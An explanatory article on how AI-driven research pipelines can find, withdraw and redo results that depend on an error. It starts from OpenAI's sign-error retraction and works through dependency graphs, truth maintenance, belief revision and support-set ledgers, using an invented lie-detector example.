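# How automated research can withdraw and redo work built on an error

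## When a result that others were built on turns out to be wrong

Researchers usually build on earlier work, taking data from one project and a measuring method from another, and relying on findings they have not checked themselves. When one of these turns out to be wrong, the papers, software, decisions, and now AI models that depend on it all come into question. Human science deals with this through corrections and retractions, but the process is slow and misses many cases.

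AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do a growing part of research. They can build new results on old ones much faster than people can reread them, but they can also keep records that few people have the patience for. If a research pipeline tracks what each result depends on, software can find the work affected by an error, withdraw it and redo the parts that need it. The methods are mostly old. Engineers developed them for databases and for the tools that assemble large programs, and AI researchers have worked on related methods, called truth maintenance, since the 1970s.

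### OpenAI's sign error

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub. An unreleased internal AI model had produced the results, which concern 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Less than a day later, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent manuscripts used.

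A sign error is a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse. Suppose an argument needs two quantities to cancel, 5 − 5 = 0, and every later step relies on that zero. If the minus should have been a plus, the sum is 10 and the later steps don't follow. A construction is an object that a mathematician builds to have some useful property. If its definition contains a wrong sign, the object may lack that property, and any paper that uses it has a gap, even if the paper's own reasoning is correct.

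The real error was in far more technical work than this. One of the withdrawn manuscripts, which Retraction Watch links to, is titled "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds". Roughly, the question is whether certain abstract quantities attached to an eight-dimensional shape come from smaller shapes within it that are defined by polynomial equations. Withdrawing the manuscript removed a proof but did not show that the theorem was false, so the question was left open.

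OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. So 719 of the 722 stayed up, 14 of them in a new version. Some revisions patched a proof, which doesn't affect people who have used only the theorem, as long as the theorem stays the same. Others corrected the statement itself, which is more serious because somebody may have relied on the part that changed. OpenAI also spelled out assumptions and dependencies more clearly and fixed one outdated citation. The work on dependencies suggests that some manuscripts had not made it clear enough what they depended on, which a reader needs to know to trace an error.

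According to 金融界, a company spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. Each of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with an explanation of the gap.

A computer had already checked the proofs in part of the collection. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's statement accompanying the release, said that the company was sharing versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean rejects a proof in which a needed cancellation fails, so it could have caught this error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, marks which groups of papers in its fields have a Lean version and quotes OpenAI's caution that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The broken argument presumably came from the part of the collection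 that had no Lean version.

As well as helping to catch errors, Lean makes it easier to clean up after them. A Lean proof has to name every earlier theorem it uses, or the computer will not accept it, so the list of dependencies is complete, at least within the formal part. The bibliography of an ordinary paper does not separate the works its argument depends on from those cited as a courtesy.

This correction was relatively easy. OpenAI held all the files in one place, and the dependent papers came from the same release. The error was found after the three manuscripts had been public for one day, so outside readers had little time to build on them.

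### Tracing what depends on what

The OpenAI case can be drawn as a dependency graph with three points, one for each manuscript, and arrows from the faulty one to the two that used its construction. The points in a dependency graph are results, including datasets and programs, and an arrow runs from each result to whatever somebody built on it. The faulty manuscript is upstream of the other two, which are downstream of it. Indirect use also counts, so a fourth paper that relied on one of those two would have been downstream of the sign error even if its author had never opened the faulty manuscript. Everything downstream of a faulty result is called the cascade.

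To draw the arrows, someone needs to know each result's provenance, meaning the data, code, model and earlier results that went into it. OpenAI published some provenance with the manuscripts: ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and statistics on how many problems the model attempted. Ten summaries is not much for 722 papers, and outsiders cannot run the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that some mathematicians doubted whether they could build on the findings without access to the model.

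The doubt is perhaps less damaging for a proof than for other kinds of research, because a reader can check a proof line by line, whoever made it and however they did so. But if an experiment's write-up gives an average of raw data that came from a buggy script, even the most careful reader may see nothing wrong on the page. Most of what AI research agents produce is experimental work, such as training runs, measurements and comparisons of methods. For this work, the provenance is often the only way to find out that a result has a problem.

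### Four tasks after an error

After an error is discovered, people, or the software they have put in charge, have to find the work built on it, take that work out of use, redo what they can, and deal with the rest.

To find the work that depends on a faulty result, a computer starts at that result and follows the arrows to everything it can reach. This is trivial when the graph is complete, but it is the hardest of the four tasks when arrows are missing, because the search can then miss a whole branch of later work.

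The next step is to invalidate the results that turned up, which means marking them as unusable until somebody has checked or redone them. Marking a result this way doesn't imply that it is false, so a pipeline can invalidate a hundred results within seconds of a bug being reported and sort out afterwards which of them were fine. Two kinds of error are possible. Over-invalidation is the withdrawal of a result that still has good grounds, and it wastes sound work. An escape is an invalid result that stays in use after the correction, so that people or agents go on building on it. A more cautious rule for invalidating results leads to more over-invalidation and fewer escapes.

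Recomputing a result means producing it again from corrected inputs. OpenAI put the average result in its release at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, so another attempt at one of the three broken proofs would be cheap, though it might fail. TechSpot noted that the company had spent millions of dollars on computing for an earlier project, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, so redoing that work because of an early error could be far more expensive. Mathematicians outside OpenAI can try to repair a proof by hand or with another model, but only OpenAI can run the original model again.

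Rerunning the work cannot fix every consequence of an error. A reader may have already changed plans because of a paper, a company may have shipped a product, or a committee may have turned down a grant application because the problem looked solved. People can reconsider these decisions, compensate for them or live with them.

### A lie detector with a bug in its labels

The mathematical case is simple, and nobody seems to have made a decision or trained a model based on the three manuscripts. An invented example can show how an error affects decisions and models. Suppose a team wants to build a lie detector for AI, a program that reads a conversation with a model and estimates whether the model is being deceptive. The team needs training conversations labeled "honest" or "deceptive", so it writes a script, L, to label them. L has a bug that makes it mislabel some conversations, and work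 continues for a while before anyone notices.

| Name | What it is (all invented) | What it draws on directly |
|---|---|---|
| L | The labelling script with the bug | Nothing else listed here |
| D | The dataset of labelled transcripts | L |
| P | The lie detector | D |
| S | P's score on transcripts that the team held back from training | D and P |
| K | The decision to drop a rival detector | S |
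| E1 | An experiment that uses P | P |
| E2 | An experiment that uses neither D nor P | Nothing else listed here |
| C1 | A claim for which one of the two experiments is enough | E1 or E2 |
| C2 | A claim that needs both experiments | E1 and E2 |
| M | A model whose training transcripts the team filtered with P | P |

Of the nine items other than L, eight are in the cascade. Only E2 is outside it.

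The score S may not have revealed the bug, because the held-back transcripts also got their labels from L. If L mislabels the same sort of transcript everywhere, P learns the mistake in training and then scores well for reproducing it. The team concludes from the good score that P beats the rival, and drops the rival. But the rival may have scored lower because it was right about the transcripts that L mislabeled.

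Now somebody finds the bug. Fixing L takes a few minutes, and rebuilding D, retraining P and measuring S again might take a day. The team can then redo E1 if it kept the materials, and C2 has to wait for the new E1. C1 also draws on E1, but E2 alone is enough to support it, so tracing the dependencies doesn't settle whether the team should withdraw C1.

K and M are harder to correct. A new S can show that dropping the rival was a mistake, but the team can't recover the months in which nobody worked on it. M has already learned from whatever P let through, so correcting P doesn't change M. The team could retrain M from the start, but that may cost thousands of times as much as everything else in the table. And in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, further rounds of work may not reveal such a mistake on their own.

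### What delay costs

The amount of work to withdraw or redo depends on how long the error went unnoticed. The following calculation illustrates this with made-up assumptions, not measurements from a real pipeline.

Suppose a record holds 1,000 results, one of which is bad, and each new result draws on three earlier ones picked at random. A result is tainted if it is the bad one or depends on it, directly or through other results. A tainted result may still be true, as C1 in the invented example may be.

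If the record holds N results and T of them are tainted, a new result is clean only if all three of its picks are clean, which has a probability of (1 − T/N)³. The chance that it is tainted is therefore 1 − (1 − T/N)³, which is close to 3T/N while taint is rare. At that rate, the number of tainted results grows by about 3% whenever the record grows by 1%, so it grows roughly as the cube of the record's size and increases about eightfold when the record doubles.

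That gives about 8 tainted results when the record reaches 2,000. At 5,000 there are about 120, and at 10,000 about 870. A pure cube would give 125 and 1,000 for the last two. The real curve falls behind it because, as taint spreads, a new result more often picks two tainted ones at once, and it can only become tainted once. Treating the growth as smooth, the tainted share of a record that has grown r-fold is close to

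1 − 1/√(1 + 0.002r²).

By this formula half of all results are tainted once the record has grown about 39-fold, to some 39,000.

Chance plays a large part in any single case. Over many runs of the random process, the averages are about 8, 117 and 790, but individual runs vary widely, mostly because of the early picks. There is a one in eight chance that no result has used the bad one by the time there are 2,000 results, and correcting it then takes almost no work. In other runs, a handful of early results use it, and later results that build on those are affected too.

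Real researchers don't pick their inputs at random either. They use the same labelling script or standard dataset repeatedly, so an error in one would spread faster than the cube. A side result in an obscure manuscript may never be used. The figures are best taken as a reason to worry about the shape of the curve, not as a forecast for any particular error.

The calculation does show that the spread of an error depends on how many results are added, not on how many days pass. A group of people adding 100 results a month would take seven and a half years to go from 1,000 to 10,000, and in that time somebody may well stumble on the mistake. An automated pipeline adding 1,000 a day would take nine days, so it has to find its errors about 300 times sooner to limit taint to the same amount.

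OpenAI's three manuscripts were public for only a day, but at least one of them was older. The folder for the paper on Weil classes is dated September 18, eighteen days before the release. According to TechSpot, the model kept producing proofs privately in the weeks before publication. During that time, no outside mathematician could have spotted a wrong sign.

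## Working out which conclusions lose their support

The team in the invented lie-detector example has found the bug in its labelling script, L, and needs to know which of its other results have lost their support. Even if its dependency graph is complete, with an arrow for everything that each result drew on, the team still has to work this out.

The simplest method is to follow the arrows from L and flag the whole cascade. Computer scientists call this a reachability search. It follows each arrow at most once, so it is fast even on a very large graph. In the example, it flags eight results, including C1 and C2.

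Flagging C1 is a mistake, because E2 alone is enough to support it. But an arrow only shows that somebody used an experiment to support a claim, not whether the claim needs that experiment. C1 and C2 each have one arrow from E1 and one from E2, so no method that uses only the arrows can treat them differently.

This kind of over-invalidation is worst for the claims with the most evidence. Suppose any one of three experiments is enough to support a claim, and each has an independent 10% chance of being downstream of the error. The claim loses its support only if all three are downstream, a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. Reachability flags the claim if any of them is downstream, a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With a single experiment, both probabilities would be 10%, so under this rule replicating a finding makes it more likely to be withdrawn.

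### Recording the reasons

AI researchers met the same problem in programs that reasoned from assumptions they might later have to give up. In 1979, Jon Doyle published a design for a separate module to handle it, called the truth maintenance system. The rest of the program draws conclusions, while the module stores a justification for each and works out which ones still hold, without considering what they are about. In *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the systems that followed, McAllester (1990) thought the important idea was the separate module, not any particular mechanism inside it.

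*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarizes Doyle's design. Every statement is "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A justification has an in-list and an out-list, and it is valid if everything on its in-list is in and everything on its out-list is out. A statement is in if it has at least one valid justification. The out-list allows a statement to be believed by default. For example, the team could accept L with an empty in-list and "L has a bug" on the out-list, so L stays in until somebody reports a bug.

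When the report arrives, the system marks "L has a bug" as in and L as out. D's only justification has L on its in-list, so D goes out too, followed by P, S, K, E1 and M. For the decision K and the model M, being out means only that the reasons for them are gone. C2 goes out because its only justification has both experiments on its in-list, and E1 is now out. C1 stays in because it has two justifications, one for each experiment. If the system was relying on the one with E1, it switches to the one with E2.

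The system keeps the justifications of statements that are out, so if the bug report was wrong, the team can withdraw it and restore all eight results without rerunning anything.

### Claims that support each other

Checking that a claim has one valid justification isn't quite enough. Suppose the team in the invented example adds two claims. C3 is that models give longer answers when they lie, and it rests on E1. C4 is that a certain model, G, lies a lot, which the team inferred from C3 and the fact that G gives long answers. Later, somebody lists G as further evidence for C3, as an example of a model that lies a lot and gives long answers.

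After E1 is withdrawn, C3 and C4 still justify each other. Each looks supported when checked alone, but nothing outside the pair supports either of them.

One shortcut is to store the number of supports each claim has, subtract one whenever a support is lost, and withdraw the claim when the count reaches zero. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) gives an algorithm of this kind for databases, known as Counting. It is fast, but it works only where the rules contain no loops (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017, *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*). In the example, C3 starts with a count of two and C4 with a count of one. Losing E1 lowers C3's count to one and the process stops, so both claims stay in use indefinitely.

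Truth maintenance systems therefore ban circular justification. In McAllester's formulation, if Q appears anywhere in the chain of reasons for P, then P must not appear in the chain for Q. Doyle's system enforces such a ban, but it can't detect a circle from a statement's own justifications alone, so it has to trace the reasons all the way back. De Kleer gave this tracing as one of the reasons the system was cumbersome.

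Claims can form such a loop, unlike files and datasets, because people keep adding evidence to a claim after others have started to use it. A file or dataset can draw only on what existed when somebody made it.

### Labels made of assumptions

De Kleer's own system stores a label with each statement, listing the minimal sets of basic assumptions from which the statement follows. If {A} is enough, the label leaves out {A, B}.

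When the system receives a justification, it builds a label for the conclusion. It takes one set from the label of each statement the justification uses and merges them, repeating this for every possible combination. Then it deletes any merged set that contains a smaller one, or that contains assumptions known to contradict each other. In one of de Kleer's examples, x + y = 1 follows from {A, B} or from {B, C, D}, and x = 1 follows from {A, C} or from {D, E}. Together they give y = 0. The four merged sets are {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The system deletes {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and {A, B, D, E} because A, B and E are known to conflict. The label for y = 0 therefore consists of {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

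For the lie detector, let l be the assumption that L is correct, a the assumption that E1 was sound in every other respect, and b the assumption that E2 was sound. The bug report rules out every set of assumptions that contains l.

| Result (all invented) | Label before the bug report | Label after it |
|---|---|---|
| D, P, S, K, M | {l} | Empty |
| E1 | {l, a} | Empty |
| E2 | {b} | {b} |
| C1 | {l, a} or {b} | {b} |
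| C2 | {l, a, b} | Empty |
| C3, C4 | {l, a} | Empty |

The circular support between C3 and C4 causes no problem here. C3 gets {l, a} from E1 and passes it to C4. C4 passes the same set back, which adds nothing, so both labels become empty once l is withdrawn. Two claims that supported only each other would have had empty labels from the start.

Labels also make it easy to work out what would happen if an assumption failed. Before anyone suspects L, the team could find the conclusions that depend on it by looking for labels in which every set contains l. That would be a sensible way to choose which scripts to check most carefully.

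The drawback is the size of the labels. If a claim needs ten results, and each can rest on either of two separate assumptions, the claim's label has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of assumptions. With thirty such results, it has over a billion. McAllester noted that the method can take exponential time and memory in the worst case, while passing true-or-false labels along takes time proportional to the size of the record. De Kleer answered that such cases are hard to construct, and that in practice the system could handle a thousand assumptions.

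He also warned against deleting a justification directly, because this can force the system to reconsider every label it has. It is better to attach an extra assumption to any justification that might need to be removed, and to rule out that assumption later. For a research pipeline, this means deciding in advance what might turn out to be wrong. If the team didn't make "L is correct" an assumption when it built D, it has no assumption l to rule out.

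### Deleting too much and then restoring

Databases have a version of the same problem. A database often stores facts that it has worked out from other facts by rules, to save working them out again for every query. When somebody deletes one of the original facts, some of the stored conclusions have to go. The 1993 paper by Gupta and colleagues also contains an algorithm for this that copes with loops, called Delete and Rederive. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm has three phases:

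1. Delete every fact that depends on the deleted one, including facts that may have other grounds.
2. Check each deleted fact for a derivation that uses only what is left, and restore it if there is one.
3. Restore whatever follows from the restored facts, and repeat until nothing more comes back.

In the lie-detector example, the first phase is the same reachability search, which removes everything downstream of L, including C1 to C4. The second phase restores C1 because E2 remains, but it doesn't restore C2, which also needs E1. C3 needs E1 or C4, and C4 needs C3. Since E1, C3 and C4 have all been removed, neither conclusion in this circle comes back. The third phase adds nothing, because nothing in the example builds on C1.

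This order suits a research pipeline, because nobody builds on a bad result while the slower search for surviving grounds is under way.

The second phase can take a surprising amount of computation. In an example adapted from Hu and colleagues, a thousand papers each have two tags, "biology" and one that no other paper has. A rule links two tags if some paper has both. A computer creates the links by going through the papers one by one, which takes a few thousand steps. Someone then deletes all the unique tags. For each lost link, the algorithm has to check whether some other paper has both tags, and it may look through all thousand "biology" papers to do so. For a thousand such links, that is a million steps. Hu and colleagues combined Delete and Rederive with Counting to avoid these searches, and their versions were usually faster than the existing methods, sometimes by orders of magnitude.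 Another algorithm, Backward/Forward, checks whether a fact has other support before deleting it, and often outperforms Delete and Rederive, though not always.

Starting over can also be better. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023), which describes software for running such rules, points out that deleting is often much slower than adding. In the extreme case, when all the facts are deleted, rebuilding from scratch would take no work, but the algorithm still removes the conclusions one at a time. An error in something that almost every result uses, such as a shared labelling script, is close to this extreme.

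In research, searching for a conclusion's remaining support probably takes little time compared with redoing the work. A computer can run a million steps in well under a second, while retraining one detector may take a day. A thorough search is therefore worthwhile if it prevents even one unnecessary rerun.

### Support sets for research claims

Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to AI research agents in *AutoResearch*. Their Transactional Research Ledger is a program that stores an agent's runs, evidence, claims, decisions and the statements in its manuscripts. When a piece of evidence no longer holds, the ledger works out which other entries lose their support. It then saves all the changes together or none of them.

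Each claim c has a family 𝒮(c) of support sets. A support set is a group of evidence that is together enough to justify the claim. The claim can also have required premises, R(c), which it needs whichever support set it relies on, such as a dataset behind all the experiments. Other dependencies, D(c), are things like a software version or an instrument's calibration, which aren't evidence for the claim but would make somebody re-examine it if they changed. The rule is

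Live(c) ⇔ (∃S ∈ 𝒮(c) ∀e ∈ S: live(e)) ∧ (∀e ∈ R(c) ∪ D(c): live(e)).

A claim is live if every member of at least one of its support sets is live, and all of its required premises and other dependencies are live. A piece of evidence is live if nobody has rejected or replaced it, the run that produced it has not failed or been invalidated, and everything it came from is live. Because of that last condition, a bug in L reaches E1 through D and P.

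Adding each required premise to every support set would leave the same claims live, but writing the premise down once makes it harder to forget.

Conclusion C1 has two support sets, {E1} and {E2}, so either E1 or E2 is enough to support it. Conclusion C2 has only one, {E1, E2}, so it needs both. If E1 is withdrawn, E2 still supports C1, but C2 loses its support.

A simpler ledger might have one arrow from each piece of evidence to the claim and keep the claim as long as any arrow comes from something live. That keeps C1, but it also keeps C2, which should fall. Kumar and colleagues give a short proof that no set of independent arrows can express "needs both". If there is an arrow from E1 to C2, then C2 stays live when only E1 is live, although it needs both E1 and E2. An arrow from E2 fails in the same way. If neither experiment has an arrow, C2's status doesn't depend on them at all. Reachability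 has the opposite defect, since it treats every claim as needing everything it used.

Some designs for AI agents don't keep the information needed to settle this. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a memory for groups of agents that manage computer infrastructure. Each belief is stored with one set of the evidence and earlier beliefs that led to it, so C1 and C2 would both get the set {E1, E2}. A survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, lists recovery that takes dependencies into account as an open challenge.

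### How well the rule has done in tests

Kumar and colleagues generated 300 artificial research histories, each with eight claims and about 14 pieces of evidence, and rejected three pieces of evidence in each. In 815 cases the rejection should have changed something. They compared several ways of working out what should have changed.

| Method | Invalid claims withdrawn | Sound claims wrongly withdrawn | Invalid statements still allowed in the manuscript |
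|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Simple arrows | 20.5% | 0% | 78.7% |
| Reachability | 100% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Support sets (the full ledger) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The version with simple arrows caught 72.8% of the invalid claims that had a single support, and none of those that needed several pieces of evidence together. It missed some single-support claims because it also ignored where evidence came from, so support sets alone don't explain the whole gap. Reachability made mistakes only on claims with alternative support, where it withdrew 30.3% of the sound ones. A provenance graph that only reported problems identified every invalid claim but left them all in place.

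The perfect score is unsurprising. The researchers' program both generated the histories and supplied the right answers, and, as they acknowledge, a correct implementation of the rule should get everything right on a complete graph. They also describe the mix of claims as arbitrary, so the 20.5% and the 7.0% are not estimates for real research. They ran versions of Doyle's and de Kleer's systems on 900 such events, and both gave the same results as the ledger every time. This is consistent with their description of the rule as a restricted form of the older methods.

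For a second test, the team found 13 corrections of real errors in the histories of nine scientific software packages, including scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. One correction stopped a package from loading duplicate data, which cut a small stand-in table from 33 rows to 30. Another lowered the probability that a prediction model gave for one outcome from 0.700 to 0.206. For each correction, the team ran the old code, registered its output as evidence for a claim, replaced that output with the corrected code's output, and checked the ledger. In all 13 cases, the claim lost its support when the team replaced the old evidence and regained it when they verified the new evidence. The ledger also flagged a manuscript reference to the old evidence every time.

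This shows that the ledger can carry a real correction through from start to finish, but not that an AI agent would register the right support sets, because the developers registered them by hand and used a fixed script in place of the agent. They list "no independent real-paper-agent result" among the limitations. They have planned but have not run a study with at least 60 corrections, in which two people would judge what each correction affects without seeing the ledger's answers.

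In a smaller pilot with ten of the corrections, support sets identified exactly the right consequences in all ten cases, while simple arrows did so in six and reachability in four. The developers wrote the graphs and answers for this pilot too.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. With 100,000 claims, each with its own evidence and decision, the ledger took 0.2 seconds on a laptop to work out what had lost its support. The whole update took 65 seconds, mostly because the program checks and rewrites its entire record each time.

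### Withdrawing a claim without denying it

One of the 13 corrections changed a formula for variance in squidpy, a package for analysing biological tissue. A p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, fell from 0.0444 to 0.0209. Both values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Anyone who had claimed a significant effect would have been right to withdraw the claim while the calculation was in doubt, but the error would not have justified announcing that there was no effect.

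The logic of this comes from belief revision theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). They distinguish contraction, which is giving up a belief, from revision, which is adopting a belief that conflicts with the old ones. After contracting by a claim p, a reasoner believes neither p nor not-p. The reasoner needs separate grounds to then add not-p.

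The bug in L gives the team a reason to stop believing that P beats the rival detector, but no reason to believe that the rival is better. An agent that recorded "P is worse" would be adding an unsupported claim, and other agents might build on it. The ledger avoids this by labelling a claim "stale" when it has lost its support and "contested" when there is evidence that still stands both for and against it.

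Belief revision theory also shows why it helps to keep the reasons for each belief. Its guiding idea is to change beliefs as little as possible. C2 doesn't contradict the discovery of the bug, so by that standard alone the team could keep believing it. The team knows to withdraw C2 because it recorded that C2 needed E1.

Sometimes a conclusion is found to be wrong before the error behind it is known. Suppose a new experiment contradicts C2, and nobody knows why. C2 followed from E1 and E2 together, so at least one of them must be wrong, but logic doesn't determine which. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson consider the largest subsets of the existing beliefs that don't imply C2, select the preferred ones, and keep the beliefs those have in common. The preference has to come from outside the theory. In research, that usually means checking the experiments until somebody finds the fault. The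 methods above can then be used.

### Evidence that gets weaker

All of these methods treat support as either present or absent. Suppose any one of three experiments is enough to support a claim, and each has an independent 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all three are misleading is 0.1%. If one is found to be misleading, the chance that the other two are as well rises to 1%. If two are, the chance that the third is as well is 10%. The claim is then a hundred times more likely to have no sound support than it was at the start, but the ledger's rule still counts it as live.

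The rule can also be too strict. If L mislabeled only a handful of conversations, redoing E1 might give almost the same result, but E1 still counts as invalid until the team redoes it. This is a reasonable precaution, though it means a trivial bug and a disastrous one lead to the same list of withdrawn claims.

Hidden connections between experiments are a more serious problem. Suppose two experiments each have a 10% chance of giving a misleading result, and either is enough to support a claim. If their faults are independent, both mislead 1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from a fault they share, both mislead about 5.3% of the time. A complete graph shows a shared dataset or program, because both experiments have arrows from it. It may not show that the same AI model designed both experiments and overlooked the same problem in each. The ledger cannot represent this kind of statistical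 dependence. Kumar and colleagues advise recording any common source as shared ancestry or as a required premise, and flagging the case as a limitation.

Someone also has to decide which evidence is enough to support a claim. Kumar and colleagues propose asking what would have to happen to the claim if one piece of evidence proved invalid and everything else stayed the same. They have not yet measured how often two experts would give the same answer. If an agent registers evidence E1 and E2 as alternatives when the claim needs both, the claim will wrongly keep its support when one of them proves invalid, even though the graph has all its arrows.

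## When the record of dependencies is incomplete

The methods above work on a finished dependency graph. A person or program first has to record the dependencies, and one omission can keep a bad result in use. In the invented lie-detector example, suppose nobody recorded that experiment E1 used the detector P. A search from the faulty labelling script, L, still finds the dataset, the detector and the model M, but it doesn't reach E1. E1 therefore stays in use, and so does C2, the claim that depends on it.

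### Declared and observed dependencies

An author or agent can declare what a result depends on, or the system can observe it by logging every file, tool output and message the agent read while making the result.

A declaration of dependencies can be incomplete because whoever makes it may forget some of them. An agent that lists its inputs after a long task may leave out a configuration file, or a number it took from another agent's message. A paper's reference list is a poor declaration of its dependencies, because authors sometimes leave out works they relied on.

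A log of what the agent read avoids the problem of undeclared dependencies, but it can't show whether a claim needs everything in the log. The ledger that Kumar and colleagues built therefore relies on a declared list of what supports each claim, and it doesn't check for dependencies that nobody declared.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Logs record influence, but deciding which claims to withdraw depends mostly on support.

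The usual format for such records is PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. Its three core classes are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents (people or programs responsible for an activity). In the invented example, the activity is a run of the labelling script, which used two entities, L and the unlabeled conversations, to generate a third, the dataset D. The agent is whichever team member or AI agent started the run. PROV's arrows point from a result to whatever it came from, so a program has to follow them in reverse to find the cascade.

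The PROV standard is general, and several groups have extended it. ProvONE adds details about scientific workflows, PROV-ML covers the training and evaluation of models, and PROV-DfA covers the actions of people who steer a workflow. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) adds AI agents. PROV already had an "agent" class, and earlier researchers had extended it for multi-agent systems, but they did so before language models ran workflows, so their versions lack concepts that agents based on language models need.

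People don't always keep or publish the records, even when a standard format exists. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had released. It found code for 83% of the systems, but execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) for only 38%. Without traces or seeds, an outsider who learns of an error can read the code but can't tell which inputs a particular result used.

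### What a missing arrow does

Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, describe a system that organizes AI agents for long scientific tasks. It keeps a permanent ledger of every result it has accepted, and an active list of those that agents may still use as premises. When a premise fails, the system removes everything downstream of it from the active list. If A is the old list, I the set of failed premises, cl(I) those premises with everything downstream, and N the newly accepted results, the new list is

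A′ = (A \ cl(I)) ∪ N.

Wong and colleagues prove that no path leads from a premise known to be bad to any result on the active list. Their proof assumes that the record for each result includes every input that could affect it. If one arrow is missing and no other path leads from the error to the result, the result isn't in cl(I) and stays on the list. Everything agents have built on that result also stays, except work that another recorded path connects to the error.

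The ledger can't detect this failure from its own records. Kumar and colleagues left some true dependency arrows out of a set of artificial histories, gave every claim a decoy piece of evidence so that it still looked supported, and then rejected all the true evidence. With 40% of the arrows missing, 40.7% of the invalid claims stayed in use. The ledger's own count of such claims was zero at this and every other rate they tried.

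In a further experiment, they damaged the graph in different ways and measured how many invalid statements the ledger still allowed in a manuscript.

| Damage to the recorded graph | Invalid statements still allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of arrows missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of arrows missing | 24.2% |
| 50% of arrows missing | 80.9% |
| Half of the "needs both" groups split into separate arrows | 45.4% |
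| All of the "needs both" groups split | 57.1% |
| 10% false arrows added | 23.4% |
| 30% false arrows added | 61.2% |

Missing arrows do more harm than their number suggests because a correction has to travel along several arrows in a row. If three arrows lie between an error and a statement, and each has a 5% chance of being absent, the chance that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. At 10% it is about 27%. These figures are close to the measured 17.2% and 24.2%, although the artificial histories contain paths of various lengths. A missing arrow near the start of a path also keeps the correction from reaching everything after it. For example, without the arrow from P to E1, the correction misses every claim that needs E1.

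Splitting a "needs both" group leaves every input in the record but turns the inputs into alternatives, so C2 would still count as supported by E2 after E1 is withdrawn.

False arrows cause a similar problem, even when every true arrow is in place. If somebody has registered an irrelevant experiment as support for a claim, the experiment looks like alternative evidence, so the claim is kept after its real evidence has been withdrawn.

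These histories are synthetic too, so the percentages are not forecasts for real projects. Kumar and colleagues also damaged the graphs at random, but real omissions probably come in clusters. If the logging software doesn't cover messages between agents, for example, every arrow that should come from a message will be missing, and a bad number that spread by message will be very hard to trace.

### Recording too many dependencies

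Recording an arrow whenever a dependency is in doubt is safe in Eureka. The system withdraws everything it can reach, so an unnecessary arrow may make it withdraw valid results but can't keep a bad result in use. In the ledger, whether this is safe depends on the type of arrow. Adding 10% false supports let through almost as many invalid statements as losing 10% of the true arrows.

The solution is to add links freely when they only call for a check, but to set a stricter standard for links that count as support. Wang and colleagues' scheme allows for this with a "candidate" link, which marks a possible contribution where content flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports the claim.

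Language-model agents make even this difficult. A conventional program reads the files its code names, but a language model takes in all the text in its context, and any part of that text may affect any word it writes. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem in another proof, about agents that work in parallel. The proof requires a complete list of what each task read, so it no longer applies if a dependency exists only in the model's context and the logging software missed it. Logging the whole context would satisfy the condition, but then each result would be recorded as depending on everything that came before it in the session.

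Suppose an agent produces 100 results in one session, and each result after the first uses just one earlier result, picked at random. If the tenth result is bad, an average of nine later ones depend on it, directly or through others. A log that counts the whole context as input would flag all 90 later results for withdrawal, about 81 of them unnecessarily. If the team has to redo experiments to clear them, it does about ten times as much work as it needs to.

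A team can reduce the number of possible causes of an error by giving each task a fresh context that contains only the material it needs. Eureka selects what goes into each model call, which cut the median input from 9,490 to 4,005 tokens (the word fragments that models read) without lowering the success rate. Wong and colleagues did this to save computation, but it also leaves less material to check when something goes wrong. The risk is that a summary replaces the original material. If an agent reads "the detector works well" in a summary that doesn't name its source, there is less to log, but the team also has less information for tracing the claim.

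### Finding the evidence in a long record

Even a complete log is of little use if nobody can find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a research system that saves each query, its report and the state of the code together in a structured tree. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An AI auditor then had to find the altered claims and give evidence against them. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of claims, and did the same for two other systems with less organized records.

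Each auditor's score was its F1, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of its flagged claims that had been altered, and has a maximum of 1. With the structured record, the strongest auditor scored 0.965, roughly what it would get by missing one of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagging one sound claim. With only the written report, it scored 0.268, which is worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

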